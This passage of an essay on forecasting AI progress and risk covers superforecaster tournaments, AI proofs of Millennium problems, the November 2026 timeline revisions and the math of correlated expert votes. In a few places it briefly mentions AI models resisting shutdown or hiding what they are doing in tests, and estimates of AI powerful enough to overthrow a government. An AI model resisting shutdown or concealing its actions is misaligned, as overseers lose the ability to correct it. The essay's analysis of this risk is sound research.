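The climate questions suggest why the experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate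 technology, and it would be a mistake to adjust every forecast toward faster progress.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But individuals did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Even the median showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, when using a count of opinions on a technical forecast, it is worth checking what the existing trend implies, since a crowd of skilled people may add little to it.

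### Short-term accuracy and extinction risk

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

If all 169 participants were in the comparison, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Luck also affects the scores, which makes a modest relationship harder to detect. Suppose forecasting skill correlates at 0.3 with estimates of extinction risk but explains only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on these questions. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest the data could detect.

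The scores also combine very different subjects. Someone who forecasts nuclear arsenals well may have no special insight into AI, and errors about nuclear arsenals could hide real differences in how well people understand AI. Still, people with low estimates of AI risk had no better record in this tournament than people with high ones, which undercuts the common argument that low estimates deserve more weight because better forecasters give them.

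### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts mostly expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. The experts also disagreed with each other, which accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each person's own uncertainty.

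In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

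About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

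One in ten events with a 10% probability should happen, so this result doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. It is better evidence about which panelists to believe. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and the least optimistic quarter gave at most 10%, so the result favors the first group over the second by at least 5 to 1. The result also suggests caution about treating agreement across groups as evidence of accuracy. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar numbers, probably because they had seen much of the same news.

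The panelists who gave low forecasts were well informed and had sensible arguments, but those arguments favored the wrong outcome. They said that Olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and that solving one would require new concepts or a new kind of AI. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute.

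The optimists were right, but partly for the wrong reasons. Many relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and its partners might solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved one instead, Navier–Stokes, 20 months after the statement. A reader who rated the argument poorly because companies exaggerate would have had a reasonable objection, but would have made a worse forecast.

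Some low forecasts reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Several panelists thought this made a 2027 award nearly impossible however good AI became, and they were right about the delay. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that a computer-checked proof isn't enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. A forecasting question that waits for the prize money could therefore stay open for years after AI has done the mathematics, so a tally of such forecasts would combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about when the committee will award the prize.

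The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have surprised forecasters. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could cause extinction, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky doesn't name the forecasters in that comment. If 2035 was their median estimate and they gave a proof the same chance each year until it arrived, that chance was about 8%.

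### Small revisions after large surprises

In April and May 2026, the panel again predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is a level 8 technology and agriculture a level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their original answer.

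Respondents to the same survey forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. At the time, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. This already exceeded the public's median and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

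Even so, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. The institute defined it as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and counted it as having arrived only once most panelists agree that it has. Because of that last condition, the dates are easy to misread without the full question. The institute had to revise an earlier report after readers found an error in how it presented another question about what panelists would say in the future.

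Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when forecasters expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on that benchmark. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Forecasters interpreted this milestone in opposite ways, and some superforecasters who gave early dates thought the benchmark's design would make such a win mean little.

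### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI 2027, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, checked its early predictions in February 2026. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. With data up to July, they raised the figure to about 75%.

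Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it, as did Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. AI company leaders were the main exception. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

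Company leaders had the best record of predicting the speed of AI progress in Todd's comparison, despite their obvious financial interest in optimism. They also see unreleased models, which gives them information that outsiders lack. But progress was unusually fast during the 18 months covered, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have looked accurate. Forecasts from a period of slow progress would be needed to show whether company leaders can distinguish slow periods from fast ones.

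### The revisions of November 2026

Several well-known forecasters moved their predictions earlier within about two weeks in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published its new forecasts on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of its forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

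On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its forecast to an earlier date.

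These three confirmations overlap a great deal, so counting them as separate, or counting each of the AI Futures update's six authors, would overstate the evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as their biggest source, and Patel cites it as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Both also use Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI now does, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help with the essay.

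Suppose three forecasters each start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that some milestone will arrive by the end of 2027. All three read the same report, judge that it is three times as likely to have been written if the milestone is that close, and move to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. A reader who also started at 20% and treats the three revisions as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 27 and reach 87%. The reader should move only to 43%, because all three revisions rest on one report, and shouldn't move at all after already taking that report into account.

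The forecasters can help a reader see which conclusion the report supports, but not whether it is right. The same was true of the thousand people reading a model's output in an earlier section. The report has important limits.

METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If the overall speedup were 1.4 and the same share were due to AI, the speedup from AI alone would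 be only about 1.3.

Outsiders can't determine which figure is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Patel also gives a lot of weight to evidence from mathematics, which was already public and does not depend on METR's access to Anthropic. In about two years, AI went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium problem. One objection is that mathematicians also need to ask good questions and invent theories, which AI has shown little sign of doing. Patel replies that AI research suits AI's strengths because it depends less on theory than mathematics does, since companies mainly want methods that work. Whether the evidence from mathematics carries over to AI research is debatable.

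Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before. This is plausible. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had barely changed. Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later. If an independent report gave people a reason to act on doubts they already had, the number of revisions in November reflects the timing of the report more than how much people learned that month. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

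Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, kept a median of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research without more computing power. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be confident that it could, and METR's report on one company's recent pace doesn't establish how long such a feedback loop would last.

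The two men's views are closer than they seem from comparing a median of 2040 with a forecast for 2027. Moving from a probability of 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 4, and both men thought the difference in probability was not huge.

### Speed and danger

Someone can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong that it will be dangerous. On the day METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, although it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

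Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Resolving their dispute about speed would not necessarily resolve this one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives separate probabilities for the two questions. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his estimates as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Evidence of faster progress bears directly on the first estimate but only indirectly on the second.

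A little arithmetic shows how far news about speed should move an estimate of risk. Let F be the arrival of very capable AI by some date, and D a catastrophe:

P(D) = P(F) × P(D given F) + P(not F) × P(D given not F)

The second term can't be negative, so P(D given F) is at most P(D) divided by P(F). If someone already thinks F is 90% likely, learning that F is certain can raise their estimate of the risk by at most a ninth.

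This applies to the sceptics in the eight-week debate described in the previous section. They gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. If they became certain that AI would surpass people, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise to 0.13% at most. Similarly, the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises mainly doubted the later steps from capable AI to catastrophe, which benchmark scores and mathematical proofs barely test.

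The limit is much looser when the date is a surprise. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, compared with 9% among experts. If that happens, under the formula the superforecasters' estimates of risk could rise as much as a hundredfold. How far they should rise depends on how much more dangerous AI is when it arrives early, before researchers and governments have prepared for it. Many of the people who revised their dates in November think early arrival is far more dangerous, but their record of forecasting the speed of AI progress is not evidence that they are right about the danger.

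The underestimates give some reason to distrust very low probabilities about AI. Superforecasters gave an AI winning Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and it happened. But many of the tournament's other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so outside AI, forecasters did well by generally giving low probabilities.

A forecasting record would be relevant to the danger from AI only if it included forecasts of how AI systems behave, such as how often new models resist shutdown in tests or hide what they are doing. The institute's list of resolved subjects includes AI benchmarks and other signs of progress, but not this kind of behavior.

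## Working through one tally on an AI risk argument

Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI risk is 10% likely, and then learns from a poll that 60 of 100 AI researchers accept an argument for it. The reader could reasonably conclude that the claim is almost certain, or that it is slightly less likely than before, depending on what they assume about the researchers.

### The calculation for independent voters

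The reader has to treat accepting the argument as a vote that the claim is true, although some researchers may accept the claim and reject the argument. The reader's 10% also has to come from other evidence, because otherwise the reader would count the researchers' views, or the facts behind them, twice.

Let h be the hit rate, the probability that a researcher votes correctly. Assume h is the same for every researcher, and the same whether the claim is true or false. A researcher accepts a true claim with probability h and a false one with probability 1 − h, so the likelihood ratio of one acceptance is h / (1 − h). A rejection has the inverse ratio, so it cancels one acceptance.

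For h, take the 62.2% that novices scored when choosing between arguments on problems with known answers. If the votes are also independent, the calculation goes like this:

1. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.
2. Each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.622/0.378, or about 1.65.
3. The 40 rejections cancel 40 of the 60 acceptances, which leaves a margin of 20. Multiplying the unrounded ratio by itself 20 times gives about 21,000.
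4. The new odds are 21,000 to 9, so the probability is above 99.9%.

Under these assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin between the two sides. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows that a jury vote of 507 to 493 would then be stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 instead of 12. Few people would believe that about a real jury, which is a good reason to doubt the assumptions.

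### Allowing for correlated errors

Suppose instead that the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula from the section on independent voices, the 100 researchers then count as 3.26 independent ones. The natural logarithm of 21,000 is about 9.96, and multiplying it by 3.26/100 gives 0.32. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises the probability from 10% to only 13%.

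This scaling is exact in one case. Imagine that each researcher forms an impression of the claim, expressed as a number that averages +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The errors follow bell curves with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. For someone who sees all n impressions, which add up to S,

log of the likelihood ratio = 2S / (σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

When the errors are independent, the term in square brackets equals 1. Correlation therefore divides the logarithm by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is the same as multiplying it by the effective number of voices divided by n. Clemen and Winkler also gave special attention to errors of this kind, because they are easy to work with and should often be a reasonable approximation.

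For votes, the scaling is only approximate. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes a similar approximation for teams of AI models, replacing correlated votes with a smaller number of independent ones that would vary as much. Votes with the same hit rate and the same correlation can still carry different amounts of evidence:

- If the hit rate varies smoothly from question to question around 62.2% (following what statisticians call a beta distribution), the vote has a likelihood ratio of about 1.26 and the reader should move to 12%.
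- If researchers are right 79% of the time on 71% of questions, and right only 21% of the time on the rest, the ratio is 71/29, or about 2.4, and the reader should move to 21%.

So 13% is a rough figure, though all these answers are a long way from 99.9%.

The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. For comparison, the nine AI judges that Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that experts agree with each other much more in some fields than in others, so a value from another field may not apply here.

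When voters' errors are correlated, the margin alone no longer determines how strong the evidence is. Votes of 20 to 0, 60 to 40 and 510 to 490 all have a margin of 20, and they would be equally strong evidence if the voters were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the same scaling moves a reader who starts at 10% to about 33%, 13% and 10%, respectively.

### Which input matters most

The table shows the reader's new probability for different hit rates and correlations.

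| Hit rate | Where the figure comes from | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | Experts on the simple Bayesian problem | 0.1% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 52% | Ratings of tournament forecasts | 35.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| 56% | Ratings of numerical forecasts | 93.3% | 14.7% | 11.5% |
| 62.2% | Novices, all problems | over 99.9% | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| 74.4% | Experts, nine problems | over 99.9% | 44.0% | 18.2% |

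The correlation between votes affects the answer most. At a hit rate of 62.2%, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 lowers the answer from near certainty to 22%. Once the votes are correlated, no plausible change in the hit rate has as large an effect. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the answer stays between 9% and 18% across the whole range of hit rates.

Whether the tally raises or lowers the probability still depends on the hit rate. If the hit rate is 44%, a majority in favor is evidence against the claim, and the probability falls to about 9%. The 44% estimate has a standard error of three percentage points in the study by Marcoci and colleagues, so it is only about two standard errors below chance. But a reader can't rule out that an argument about AI risk is one of those that mislead even experts.

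Being unsure of the hit rate also weakens the evidence. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson start by treating every possible hit rate as equally likely, then use the vote to update those probabilities. If the reader of our poll treats all hit rates from 50% to 100% as equally likely, and the votes are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio drops from 21,000 to about 42 and the reader's probability rises from 10% to 82%. If hit rates below 50% are just as likely as those above it, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10%.

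The size of the poll hardly matters. With a hit rate of 62.2% and a correlation of 0.3, a vote of 600 out of 1,000 would give 13.4%, compared with 13.3% for 60 out of 100. A vote of 80 out of 100 would give about 23%. The reader's starting point has a much larger effect. The same 60 votes would move one reader from 1% to 1.4% and another from 50% to 58%, so the poll does little to reduce a strong disagreement between them.

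### People who say yes too easily

So far, this example has assumed that researchers are as good at accepting true claims as they are at rejecting false ones. That may be wrong for arguments about AI risk, because some people accept any argument that sounds reasonable and others reject anything speculative. List shows that when the two abilities differ, the margin of votes alone isn't enough to work out how likely a claim is to be true, even if the voters are independent.

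Suppose the researchers are agreeable and would accept the argument 80% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Their average hit rate is 60%. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or 1.33, and a rejection has one of 20/40, or 0.5, so one rejection outweighs two acceptances. With the same correction for a correlation of 0.3, the 60 acceptances and 40 rejections lower the probability from 10% to about 7%, because we would expect 60% of these researchers to accept the argument if the claim were false.

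Now suppose the voters are reluctant, and would accept the argument 40% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. Their average hit rate is again 60%, but the same vote now raises the probability to about 23%. The reader therefore needs to know how often the voters accept arguments for false claims in order to interpret a majority. A poll could estimate this by including arguments for settled claims whose answers the voters are unlikely to know.

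### Why nobody has measured the hit rate for AI risk

Measuring a hit rate takes resolved questions, and the main claims about AI risk have none.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran into this problem in *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models choose between proposals for safety research. They had no outcomes to use as an answer key, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers. These researchers agreed only an estimated 53% of the time before discussion. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgments raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with clearly different scores raised it to 77%.

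Low agreement limits how often the researchers can have been right. If each comparison has a correct answer and errors aren't negatively correlated, people who agree 53% of the time can be right at most about 62% of the time on average. For 77% agreement, the maximum is about 87%, but the true rate could be far lower, because agreement can't show that the researchers were right.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does use outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts and 20 AI models design experiments for eight AI research tasks, then scored the results. But they deliberately chose tasks with easy verification and quick feedback, and AI risk has neither.

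### Possible stand-ins

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to our invented poll, because AI researchers answered questions about AI and their answers were checked. Researchers in language processing read descriptions of two research ideas and predicted which had performed better in published experiments. The majority of five researchers was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be about 15 points higher or lower. Using only the best researcher on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues used the same questions to pick those researchers.

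Individual predictions matched the majority 75.1% of the time, only about 6 percentage points above the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The chance rate is that high because each person's vote counts toward the majority.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) provides both of the inputs we need for a single panel. Dooskin asked 15 experts in web design testing which of two versions of a page had won a real test with customers. They agreed with each other well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.53), but their accuracy was no better than guessing, and the 15 counted as about 1.8 independent experts. If AI researchers were like this panel, even a vote of 90 to 10 should leave the reader's estimate at 10%. Dooskin works for a company that sells AI predictions of such tests, and so has an interest in showing that human experts are weak.

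Neither task is much like judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but the ratings of forecasting rationales, with hit rates of 52% to 56%, are the closest match. At those rates and with a correlation of 0.3, a reader who starts at 10% would move to between 10.5% and 11.5%.

The organizer could get a better stand-in by asking the same 100 researchers about arguments for claims that will resolve within a year or two, such as whether new AI models will try to avoid shutdown in a standard test. Their answers would show how often they accept true and false claims, and how correlated their errors are. The organizer would need many claims, because if the correlation is 0.3, the 100 votes on each claim would be worth only about three independent votes. Even with 100 claims, the group's hit rate would be uncertain by about five points either way, roughly the difference between 52% and 57%.

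Even then, the reader would have to assume that skill on short-term claims carries over to long-term ones. The next large set of questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament will resolve in 2030. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* does not settle how much a group that is mostly right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

### A checklist for reading a tally

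- **Who was asked?** Find out how many people declined to answer. If supporters of an argument are twice as likely to respond as opponents, a 60–40 result means that only about 43% of the people contacted support it.
- **What were they asked?** A vote that an argument is "compelling" may say little about its conclusion. Check whether the poll included any arguments for false claims, since a yes from people who accept nearly everything is weak evidence.
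- **What had they seen?** Assume a higher correlation if they relied on the same report or could see the votes so far.
- **Which groups do they belong to?** Look at each group's votes separately, because a total of 60 can hide a split of 45 out of 50 in one group and 15 out of 50 in the other.
- **Has anyone scored them on related questions?** If so, use their measured hit rate and correlation in place of the assumed ones. If not, repeat the calculation with a hit rate just below 50% and another just above it, and see whether the decision at hand would change.
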